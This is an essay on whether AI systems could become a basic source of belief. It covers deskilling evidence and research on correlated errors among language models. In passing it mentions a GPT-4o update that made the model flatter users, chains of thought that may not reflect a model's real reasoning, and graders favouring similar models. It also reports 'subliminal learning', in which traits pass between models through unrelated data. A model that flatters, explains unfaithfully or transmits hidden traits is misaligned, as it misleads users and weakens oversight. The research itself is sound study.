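People who distrust the companies that make AI systems can stop using the systems, but they can't give up their senses in the same way. Someone who distrusts her eyes can't keep them closed for long, and while they are closed she has to rely on her other senses. Some philosophers think it is reasonable to rely on basic sources of belief, such as sight, because people have no alternative. If they are right, whether AI could become a basic source depends partly on whether people will still be able to do without it.

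### Alston's argument from having no alternative

In *Perceiving God* (1991) and *The Reliability of Sense Perception* (1993), Alston asked what people should do once they realise that they cannot vindicate their basic sources. His answer, which Mullen (2005) closely paraphrases in *Practical Rationality and Idiosyncratic Beliefs*, begins with the point that people cannot investigate anything, including the reliability of a source, without using some source. They cannot seriously consider giving up belief altogether, because they form beliefs all day whether they want to or not. They might imagine replacing their sources, but they would have no better argument for the replacements. Alvin Plantinga, summarising the argument in *The Argument for Practical Rationality*, adds that the change would be extremely difficult and disruptive. Alston concluded that it is rational to keep using established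 sources unless they are found to be unreliable or to lead to serious contradictions.

He called this practical rationality, as distinct from epistemic rationality, which a belief has when good evidence supports it. He then argued that anyone who uses a source is committed to regarding it as reliable, so if using a source is practically rational, regarding it as reliable is too. *Practical and epistemic justification in Alston's "Perceiving God"* (2008) rejects the stronger claim that it is then epistemically rational to believe that the source is reliable. The objection seems right. A patient with only one drug available may be wise to take it, but the lack of other drugs is no evidence that it works.

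Alston's argument gives little support to treating present-day AI as a basic source of belief. People can investigate AI with their eyes, memory and reasoning. They can stop believing AI systems without giving up belief in general, and they can go back to methods that most adults already know. Alston also restricted the argument to socially established sources. He thought a practice that has lasted for generations has "earned a right to be considered seriously", since it probably would not have lasted unless it put people in touch with reality. He wrote that newcomers "will have to prove themselves".

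Mullen disputes this restriction. He imagines a world, Epistopia, where no belief has ever turned out to conflict with another. People there would have no reason to distrust a new way of forming beliefs, so by Alston's reasoning it would be rational to use it from the start. Mullen concludes that newness counts against a source in the actual world only because unusual ways of forming beliefs have so often failed. Whether or not he is right, AI will eventually stop being new. But a practice can last because it is convenient or comforting, as astrology has, so a century of widespread use would be weak evidence that AI is reliable unless people had also been able to notice its mistakes.

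By 1995 Alston had dropped the argument. He had hoped it would let people judge all their sources from a neutral position, but he came to think that no such position exists, because the argument's own premises come from perception, memory and reasoning. He replaced it with the simpler view that every inquiry starts from "the belief forming dispositions with which we find ourselves at the moment". People can remove contradictions among these dispositions and may occasionally have to abandon one, but they cannot appeal to anything beyond them.

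People who grow up relying on AI may have no independent way to judge it, and Alston's simpler view would let them trust it without first showing that it is reliable. One generation could then need evidence of a system's reliability before trusting it, while the next would not, although the system had become no more reliable.

### Projects that people cannot give up

A lack of alternatives might help explain why people's beliefs are justified, as well as why it is sensible to carry on as they are. *How Are Basic Belief-Forming Methods Justified?* (Enoch and Schechter 2008) begins with a parable by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. A blind man lost in the mountains feels a trail with his stick. He does not know whether it leads to safety or over a precipice, but he follows it because it is his only chance.

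If a project depends on a method, a person can either use the method or give up the project. Enoch and Schechter think there are some projects that people cannot rationally give up, such as explaining the world around them, deciding what to do, planning for the future and evaluating their own thinking. On their account, a person is justified in using a method as basic if there is a project she is rationally required to pursue such that:

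1. she can succeed in the project by using the method, and
2. she cannot succeed in the project if the method is ineffective.

She does not need evidence that the method is reliable, and she does not need to know that it meets these conditions. The second condition requires only that if anything works, this method does, so other methods might work too.

The first condition means that depending on a method is never enough to justify using it. Enoch and Schechter imagine a community whose members reason by counter-induction, which is roughly expecting the future to be unlike the past. These people might depend on it so heavily that they could not plan without it, but they cannot succeed with it either, so they are not justified in using it. A society that had handed all its planning to a hopelessly unreliable AI system would likewise not be justified in relying on that system.

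Present-day AI usually fails one part of the test. If AI storm forecasts turned out to be worthless, people could still plan for the future, as they did before AI forecasts existed, so the forecasts do not meet the second condition. If AI were the only way to prove certain theorems, it would meet the second condition for that project, but nobody is rationally required to prove those theorems. AI would pass the test only if people needed it for something as fundamental as planning.

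People could lose their alternative to relying on AI. Enoch and Schechter count a project as successful only if people achieve enough of its aims to make it worthwhile. If AI systems ran markets and designed medicines in ways that nobody could follow, planning without AI might go so badly that it was no longer worth doing. AI would have more difficulty meeting the condition that Kelley proposes in a later paper. She considers an account like Enoch's too pragmatic, and accepts only methods that people need for projects essential to inquiry.

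### Three ways to lack an alternative

When people say they have no alternative to AI, they may mean that nothing else can answer the question, that the other ways of answering it are much worse, or that they have stopped using them. These situations support trust in AI to different degrees.

Research mathematics could provide an example of a question that only AI can answer. Suppose a system reports that a conjecture is true, but its argument is too intricate for any mathematician to follow and nobody manages to translate it into Lean. Mathematicians can then either believe the system or leave the question open, which they are used to doing. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes, dates from 1742 and stayed unproved for centuries. Anyone can withhold belief about one theorem, even though Alston was right that nobody can give up belief altogether.

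Leaving a question open is harder when someone has to act. A patient with a fatal illness may have to decide today whether to take a drug that only an AI system can assess. But she can act on the system's answer without believing it. Similarly, Reichenbach's blind man has good reason to follow the trail, but, as Enoch and Schechter point out, he is not justified in believing that it will lead to safety.

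In forecasting, the alternative to AI could be much worse. Suppose that forecasters can warn of a hurricane five days ahead with AI and only two days ahead without it. No sensible government would give up the extra three days. But people can know that forecasts without AI are worse only if they have checked both kinds against what happened. That comparison is independent evidence that AI is reliable about hurricanes, so AI is a derived source, and people don't need to argue that they lack an alternative to justify relying on it.

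The comparison has to be a good one, though. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov et al., 2026) cites a review of studies that claimed AI had outperformed clinicians. Very few of them had a design that could reliably support the claim. Comparisons also go out of date. If nobody had forecast a hurricane without AI for thirty years, nobody would know how well people could still do it.

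People could lose a good alternative to AI by no longer using it, as might happen in medicine. Doctors who let AI examine their patients' scans may gradually get worse at reading scans themselves, and medical schools may stop teaching students to read them. The scans would be no harder to read than before, but a patient who wanted a human opinion might not find anyone able to give one. This loss of skill seems the most likely way for AI to become indispensable for ordinary questions, and researchers have begun to study whether it is happening.

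### Skills that people lose or never learn

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021 to help doctors spot growths in the bowel during colonoscopies. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used AI. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

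They measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. The rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors were experienced, and the drop remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. If the introduction of AI caused the drop, then within months doctors were finding adenomas in about a fifth fewer patients when they went back to working without it.

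But the researchers did not randomly choose which doctors would be exposed to AI, so something else may have changed. The centres did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, and busier doctors may miss more. Even when they used AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, lower than their rate before they had the tool. Lost skill could explain this only if it outweighed the tool's help. A heavier workload or a change in the patients would explain it more simply. The study also could not show how long any loss of skill would last.

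Other people may never acquire a skill at all. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 software developers, mostly junior, to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. The developers with AI did not finish significantly faster on average, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. This experiment is better evidence of causation than the Polish study, but it was small and covered a single short session.

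However, developers in the study who used AI to ask about concepts or explain the code did well on the quiz. They chose to use it that way, so they may have done well because they were keener to learn. Marchal and colleagues suggest that AI could give more people access to specialised knowledge by adapting lessons to each learner. If so, more people could check AI's answers, though the same researchers warn that poorly aligned systems could erode people's cognitive skills.

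They propose "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect human resilience. The Polish study suggests that these might have to be extensive. After the centres introduced AI, doctors still did 47% of the examinations without it. If AI did cause the drop in detection, practising unaided on nearly half of their cases was not enough to prevent it.

### Checks that people stop making

People can also keep the ability to check AI but not use it. Google's AI Overviews summarise web pages above the ordinary search results and link to their sources. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that less than 1% of people who see a summary click through to verify it. People may not have checked much before AI summaries, either. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15% of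 visits to pages without one. Google may show summaries mostly for questions that need less reading, so the summaries may not have caused the whole difference.

Readers who don't click through to a summary's sources don't necessarily believe it. Infrequent checking may also matter less when many people read the same summary. If 1% of 100,000 readers check it, those 1,000 checks are plenty to discover a mistake, provided the readers report it. But if 100,000 people each ask a chatbot a different question and 1% check the answer, 99,000 answers go unchecked.

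Explanations might discourage users from checking an AI's answers further. Many systems show a chain of thought, which reads like the steps that led to the answer but may not reflect the actual process. Lack and colleagues cite research in which explanations increased people's trust in AI even when their content was random. They do not claim that chains of thought necessarily make people defer more, but a user who reads one may feel that she has checked the answer when she has only read more of the system's output.

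Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that reliable answers weaken people's incentive to understand a subject, and that if enough people stop trying, shared standards for judging beliefs will erode. This is a philosophical argument, not a measurement, but the mechanism is plausible. People who check a system that is wrong one time in ten soon find errors, but if it is wrong one time in ten thousand, they almost never do. They would therefore stop checking, and would be badly prepared if the system later got worse.

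A few specialists could check a random sample of AI answers, so not everyone in a society needs to keep checking. But someone has to pay the specialists, and they need enough practice to stay better than a layperson. If errors were very rare, the sample would also have to be very large to find any.

### Dependence that people chose

People are born dependent on perception but are choosing to depend on AI. A case from Enoch and Schechter suggests that this difference matters. Suppose someone credibly threatens to make you systematically misperceive the world unless you adopt some unjustified way of forming beliefs. Adopting it might be wise, but you would not be justified in believing its results. They explain that you reasoned your way to the method from the threat, so it is not basic for you, and your justification for trusting it depends on what your more basic methods support.

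Someone who starts using AI because it saves time has also reasoned her way to relying on it. Under this account, a lack of alternatives cannot justify her trust in it, even if she later forgets how to work without it. She needs evidence that it is reliable, and she could have looked for some when she started.

A child who learns nearly everything from an AI tutor has not reasoned her way to trusting it, and her trust may come before any testing, like the hinge trust Coliva describes. Enoch and Schechter think a clairvoyant who could not get around without clairvoyance might be justified in relying on it, much as other people are in relying on perception. The child might be justified too, if she really could not manage without AI.

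Her reliance on AI can be reasonable even if she depends on it because of choices that earlier people made. Suppose that Reichenbach's blind man had a guide and foolishly sent him home that morning. The blind man is to blame for being lost, but feeling his way along the trail is as reasonable as it would be if he were not to blame. He could not defend sending the guide home, though, by pointing out that he would then have only the trail to rely on. Similarly, people who have lost the ability to do without AI may reasonably rely on it, but a society cannot justify letting its skills lapse by saying that it will then have no alternative.

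Chosen dependence is also usually reversible. Enoch and Schechter's conditions concern what people can do in an everyday sense, given their actual constitution. No training would let a person find her way around without any perception, but a doctor who cannot read a scan without AI could learn to if there were someone to teach her. Learning might take years, too long to help her current patients, so an individual may have no alternative on a particular day even though her society still has one. If nobody were left to teach the skill, people might have to develop it from scratch.

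### Switching to another AI

People who distrust one AI system can usually use another. Whether this counts as an alternative depends on why they distrust the first. A user who suspects that a chatbot favours its maker's products can ask a competitor's, but switching does not help if she suspects that companies train all such systems to give pleasing answers. Another system is also useful if an owner withdraws the one she relies on.

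Enoch and Schechter's account leads to a similar conclusion. They compare inference to the best explanation, which means believing whatever best explains the evidence, with a variant that ranks explanations slightly differently. They accept that people would be justified in using either, because if one were ineffective, the other presumably would be too. Two similar language models may be related in the same way. People with access to both could choose between them but would still be relying on AI.

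People may also be able to use tools they understand, instead of unaided human work or another opaque system. For example, they can check a long formal proof with a program they understand, and forecast the weather with equations that physicists wrote down. But people have to keep understanding these tools. A proof checker that only an AI system could read or repair would no longer give people an independent check.

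### Finding out whether people could still manage

Researchers could test for lost skill by randomly assigning experienced doctors to work with or without AI for two years. Both groups would then examine the same recorded cases without AI, so that differences in workload or patients could not explain the result. After that, the AI group would stop using AI, and researchers would test everyone again three months later. If the groups did equally well at the end of the two years, something else probably caused the drop in Poland. If the AI users did worse but caught up within three months, they were only out of practice and still had an alternative to AI. A gap that remained after a year of retraining would be much more worrying.

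Testing individuals would not show whether a whole profession could manage without AI. A hospital or a forecasting office could work without it for a week, much as organisations rehearse for a power cut, and record which tasks stopped, which got worse, and how long people took to recover. Repeating the exercise every few years would reveal any loss of the ability to work without AI while there were still people who could teach it.

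The hardest thing to find out would be whether people who grew up with AI can still question it. Researchers could give AI answers on ordinary subjects to these people and to others who learned the same subjects without AI. Some answers would contain planted errors that a person could find by looking, remembering or calculating. If both groups found about as many errors, growing up with AI would not have taken away people's ability to judge it independently. If those who grew up with AI found far fewer, and asked another AI system whenever they were unsure, they would be close to having no alternative to AI, even on questions that people once settled for themselves.

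## Whether AI systems fail together, and what follows

People who are unsure of one AI system's answer can ask another, and if the two agree, that seems to be a reason to believe the answer. How good a reason it is depends on whether both systems would have made the same mistake. Wittgenstein gave the example of someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. The copies would match even if the report were false, because they were all printed on the same press.

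Two witnesses support each other only to the extent that their errors are independent, meaning that if one is wrong, the other is no more likely to be wrong. People who saw a burglary from opposite sides of the street would mostly be mistaken for different reasons. If they talked it over before the police came, they may both repeat one person's error. Engineers call this kind of problem a common-cause failure, as when all of an aeroplane's engines stop because they burned the same contaminated fuel.

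### Five models with the same answer

Suppose five AI models answer yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five are wrong on one question in 100,000 (0.1⁵). They are all right 59% of the time, so about one in 59,000 unanimous answers is wrong.

Now suppose that half of each model's errors come from a shared cause, such as a false claim in text that all five trained on. On 5% of questions the shared cause makes every model wrong. On the others, each model errs separately about 5.3% of the time, which keeps its total at 10%. The chance that all five are wrong is then

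0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053⁵ ≈ 0.05.

This is 5,000 times higher than before, although no model has become less accurate. A unanimous answer is now wrong about 6.5% of the time, so asking four more models has improved reliability only a little.

With many more models, unanimity becomes a bad sign. If 100 such models all gave the same answer, it would be wrong about 92% of the time. When the shared cause of error is absent, each model still errs separately on about one question in nineteen, so a few of the hundred nearly always give a different answer. They all agree mainly when the shared cause is present and they are all wrong. Taking the majority answer avoids this problem, but that answer would still be wrong at least 5% of the time, however many models were used.

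A shared cause can also work more gradually, by making a question somewhat harder for every model. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) represents this with a score for each model *j* on each question:

*Z*ⱼ = √ρ · *U* + √(1 − ρ) · *ξ*ⱼ

*U* is a random factor common to all the models, *ξ*ⱼ is noise specific to model *j*, and a model errs when its score passes a threshold. At ρ = 0, errors are independent. At ρ = 0.5, five models that each err 10% of the time are all wrong on about 0.6% of questions, which is far less than 5% but still 600 times the independent rate. So even moderate sharing removes most of the protection that independence would give.

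### What agreement alone can reveal

If models' errors were independent, people could work out how accurate the models are without knowing any of the right answers. Suppose one model agrees with a second on 82% of yes-or-no questions, and each agrees with a third on 58%. If all three are right more often than not, the first two must be 90% accurate and the third 60%.

Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, used a more general version of this method to combine nine small language models. They estimated each model's reliability from the pattern of agreement among the models and gave more weight to those with higher estimates. The combination answered 76.9% of 1,560 questions correctly, 2 percentage points more than the best single model and about the same as a combination whose weights came from an answer key.

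This method could establish reliability on questions that nobody can check if the models made their mistakes independently. But the same three agreement rates would also appear if the third model were right 90% of the time and the first two were right only 60% of the time but shared most of their mistakes. The agreement rates alone cannot show which explanation is correct, so people would need to confirm some answers in another way. Rozza and colleagues assume independence, and they leave out any question on which all the models agree, because unanimous answers don't show which model is better. The method therefore cannot detect mistakes that all the models share, which are the ones that matter most here.

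### How often models make the same mistake

Several groups have measured how often models make the same mistakes on questions with known answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the wrong answers matched on questions that both got wrong. This excludes agreement that arises because both models answered correctly. On the 71-model leaderboard, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, while random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On the 349-model leaderboard, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

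Models from the same company were more likely to give the same wrong answer. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a different measure. Their measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, and it is zero when two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

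They also had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. The markers favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked a small model from its own family as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the small model had scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the test (41% against 51%). So when AI systems grade one another, a high grade may partly reflect shared mistakes.

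These measurements concern models that newer ones have since overtaken. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent ones as judges that had to pick the better of two responses. Their picks counted as errors when they differed from a reference choice. From the average correlation ρ between the errors of *n* judges, they calculated how many independent judges would carry the same amount of information:

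*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The table gives their results for 400 pairs of responses.

| Judges | Number | Equivalent independent judges | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six frontier models | 6 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All of the above | 11 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

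The three models from rival companies made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and their three votes amounted to little more than one independent vote. Adding weaker models brought in more independent information but did not make the group more accurate than those three, because the weaker models were wrong more often.

How often AI systems make the same mistake depends heavily on the subject. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) measured how often every model on a panel gave the same wrong answer. The rate was close to zero in competition mathematics, where wrong answers scatter, and 3% on graduate-level science questions, where models seem to share misconceptions. On Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right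 on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Averaging does not help with numerical estimates either, if models err in the same direction. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers 15 models that made rough estimates of quantities. If the models' biases had been independent, averaging all 15 estimates would have reduced the bias by a factor of 3.87, but in one set of tests the average was no less biased than a typical model.

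### Hard questions and faulty answer keys

AI models might fail together simply because some questions are hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed data like that in the two 2025 papers, using a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. Much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of AI models agreed slightly less than the statistical model predicted.

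But Jo and colleagues don't conclude that the models are independent. They judged a question's difficulty only by how many models got it wrong, so questions in a blind spot shared by all the models would look hard. They demonstrated this with simple programs for predicting people's incomes. Forty programs of one type seemed independent until the analysis included programs of other types, which got some of the supposedly hard cases right. Shared error is therefore hardest to measure when it is most widespread. In the larger leaderboard, whose models are more varied, they found clusters that followed the models' origins and concluded that some shared error there was real.

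Models may give the same wrong answer because the question is hard or because they learned the same falsehood. Either way, their agreement misleads a person deciding whether to believe the answer. The cause matters for fixing the problem, because a model with a different training history could expose a shared falsehood but might do no better on a hard question.

Mistakes in the answer key could also exaggerate shared error, particularly among the best models. Suppose the key is wrong on 4% of pairs, and each judge independently makes a real error on 4%. Each judge will appear to be about 92% accurate, and the measured correlation between their errors will be about 0.46, because good judges are marked wrong together whenever the key is wrong. Hossain and colleagues measured 0.56 for the three rival models, which appeared to be 91–93% accurate. They found that adding random mistakes to the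 key hardly changed their estimate for the small models, but those models make so many real errors that a few false ones would have little effect. Some of the 0.56 may therefore come from models agreeing on correct answers that the key marks wrong.

The forecasting figures in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) have a related problem. On 568 questions about future events, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, measured as the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. These correlations partly measure how unpredictable the events were. If two forecasters independently gave every event a 50% chance, their errors would match perfectly, because both would be 0.5 too low whenever an event occurred and 0.5 too high whenever it didn't.

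### Where shared errors come from

The most obvious reason large language models make similar mistakes is that they learn from much of the same public text, so a mistake that many websites repeat can reach all of them. Companies also use similar network designs and similar methods to train models to give answers that people like. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and suggest that changing the network design may not be enough to make models more diverse.

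None of the studies isolates the cause. Hossain and colleagues tested one explanation by further training three small models on people's preferences between responses. The models' errors became slightly less correlated, but the training was brief and used only about 200 pairs. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to predict which models would fail together. They measured how similar the patterns in two models' responses were by comparing how well a program compressed the responses together and separately, and they adjusted for the mix of characters the responses used. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, the pairs that differed most on this measure had about half as much excess shared error as the most similar pairs. The relation between difference and shared error was modest (a rank correlation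 of −0.22 after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning), but it shows that some models are better checks on each other than others, and that knowing which companies made them doesn't help much in identifying those models.

If developers train a new model on text that an older model wrote, the older model's mistakes can also become training data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up a trait from another model's text even when the text has nothing to do with that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the experimenters told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded everything except the numbers and trained a copy of the same base model on them. When they asked this "student" for its favourite animal, it often named cats.

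If false beliefs passed between models like this, nobody could find them by reading the training data. But Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It appeared when they trained a small add-on to a model's weights, but was weak if the add-on was too small or too large, and it vanished when they adjusted all the weights. It also depended on the student seeing the same introductory instructions in testing as in training. In one case, a student named wolves 50% of the time with matching instructions and 13% of the time with none, compared with 9% before training. This is a reason to watch how companies reuse model outputs, but models seem more likely to become alike by copying visible mistakes.

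### Errors that a model always makes

Many methods for catching an AI's mistakes ask it the same question repeatedly and distrust answers that vary. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the mistakes these methods miss. They collected 15 further answers to every question a model got wrong, and called the error self-consistent if all of them had the same meaning. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller models, but about as many self-consistent ones.

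Each method of detecting errors was scored by how often it rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so guessing would score 0.5. A method based on consistency scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. Scores can fall below 0.5 because a model's answers vary less when it repeats the same mistake every time than when it is usually right but sometimes answers differently.

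The reason is the same as with Roxanne's fuel gauge. Every answer comes from the same weights, so if training has built an error into them, all the answers will contain it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that a model with a systematic bias will apply that bias when evaluating itself.

*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) tests whether a model can correct such an error by arguing against itself. On three sets of medical questions, all eight candidate answers agreed more than half the time, and 13% to 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong. On a set of questions for experts, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Instructing the model to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous verdicts. Giving it documents that contradicted the verdict reversed 14–27% of the wrong ones and only 3–6% of the right ones, while irrelevant documents reversed almost none. Outside evidence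 therefore helped where self-criticism did not, but most of the wrong verdicts remained.

A second model can also provide outside evidence. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time, and Tan and colleagues improved detection of such errors by using another model's internal states. The 9.6% isn't directly comparable to the 60% in the study by Kim and colleagues, because it includes questions that the second model got right, while the 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, with three wrong options to choose from. The 9.6% may not hold for today's models, since it comes from one pair and more accurate models tend to share more errors.

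### Whether one version's record passes to the next

A track record belongs to a particular model, and by the time researchers have measured how a model errs, its developer may have replaced it. The record is then useful only if the new version is similar in the ways that affect its errors.

A model's mistakes are sometimes a good guide to its successor's. The vision version of Llama 3.2, which Meta built on an earlier Llama language model, gave the same wrong answer as a model from that earlier generation on 97% of the questions that both missed. People who knew the older model's mistakes would have known a lot about the newer one's. But the more alike two versions are, the less useful the old one is as a check on the new one. The old model is a better check on a very different successor, but most of what people learned about the old model's mistakes would no longer apply.

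An AI system's track record may not apply even to a closely related system. After an update made GPT-4o flatter its users, the earlier version's record of accuracy about history might still have been useful for judging the new version, but its record on personal advice might not have been.

Comparing two versions of an AI system can reveal errors even on questions people cannot check. If the versions give opposite answers to 20% of yes-or-no questions, one of them must be wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 10%. However, two versions that always agree could still share every mistake. A comparison can therefore show that the earlier version's record of accuracy has not carried over to the new one, but it cannot show that the new version is reliable.

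### Illusions and the separate senses

People's perceptions also fail together. A straight stick standing in water looks bent to everyone, so a hundred onlookers would give no better evidence of its shape than one. If shared errors were enough to discredit a source, they would discredit perception too.

But someone can put her hand in the water and feel that the stick is straight. The stick looks bent because light changes direction as it leaves the water, which doesn't affect the pressure she feels. Sight and touch are therefore much closer to being independent than two pairs of eyes are. They are not completely independent, because one brain interprets both, and fever or drugs can disturb them together. What a person sees can also alter what she seems to feel. In the rubber-hand illusion, people who watch someone stroke a fake hand while their own hidden hand is stroked in time may feel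 the touch as coming from the fake one.

Several language models trained on similar text are more like several people looking at an object than like one person who both sees and touches it. The nearest equivalent to touch would be a system that relied on something other than text, such as a model trained on laboratory measurements or a weather program that calculates from physical equations. If such a system agreed with the language models, a mistake copied from website to website could not easily explain their agreement.

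Human perception also changes slowly. People learned long ago that water bends light, and the lesson they passed on still applies to people's eyes today, whereas a list of one model's illusions may be out of date in a year. Each child's eyes are new, but they develop in nearly the same way as her parents' did, and she can compare what she sees with what others see throughout her life.

### Shared failure cuts both ways

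When AI systems fail in the same cases, it is more reasonable to count them as a single source of belief, as the argument that AI is a basic source requires. Consulting a second model then provides no more of an independent check on the first than looking again provides on eyesight.

The same fact weakens the case for trusting the answers. A user who has learned that models share blind spots has contrary evidence that can remove the entitlement to believe them, at least in subjects where the shared blind spots are serious. Shared blind spots also undermine Lange's proposed safeguard of reconsidering an AI's answer when a comparable system disagrees. If the two systems make the same mistakes, they will rarely disagree when the first answer is wrong.

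Complete uniformity would weaken the case for AI as a basic source, even though it would make AI most clearly one source. Like Roxanne's gauge, a completely uniform source could not catch any of its own mistakes. Perception can legitimately support itself because it contains senses that can contradict one another. An AI source that resembled perception would need parts that learned in different ways and sometimes conflicted. But if people could see for themselves that those parts agreed, and had good reason to think their errors were independent, AI would be a derived source.

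The view that AI could be a basic source of belief requires a middle case, in which AI systems vary enough to correct one another but only AI can tell whether they have done so. The measurements so far don't rule this out, but they suggest that present models are moving away from it, since the most capable ones seem to be becoming more alike.

### Measuring independence

Researchers can fairly easily show that models fail together, but they can hardly ever show that models are as independent as the best case requires. If five models are all wrong on the same 5% of questions, a test of 100 questions will almost certainly reveal it. To be 95% confident that joint failure is rarer than once in 100,000 questions, researchers would need to test the models on about 300,000 questions with known answers and find no joint failures. A more realistic aim is to find out how much the models' failures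 overlap in each subject and what causes the overlap.

To separate the causes of joint failures, researchers could train several equally accurate models, varying whether they shared data, training methods and text written by earlier models, and compare how often pairs gave the same wrong answer. If models with entirely separate data and methods still failed together as often as the others, the likely cause would be the difficulty of the questions, and more variety would not help. If joint failures fell sharply, developers could make AI systems better checks on one another by keeping their training separate. However, Goel and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to make a model less similar to others without making it worse.

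To study how models inherit errors from one another, researchers could plant a few harmless false claims in one model's training data, train a second model on its outputs and a third on the second's outputs, and count how many of the claims remained at each step. Some of the claims should never appear in the outputs, to test whether errors can pass between models without being stated.

People would also have to check the answer key, because if it were wrong, systems that agreed on the right answer would be counted as failing together. Developers could help by keeping old versions available, so that researchers could put the same questions to every version. If systems rarely failed together even as the questions became harder, their agreement would deserve some weight on questions slightly harder than those tested. If joint failure rose towards the 79% of wrong unanimous answers on the expert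 medical questions, agreement on still harder questions would be a reason for suspicion.
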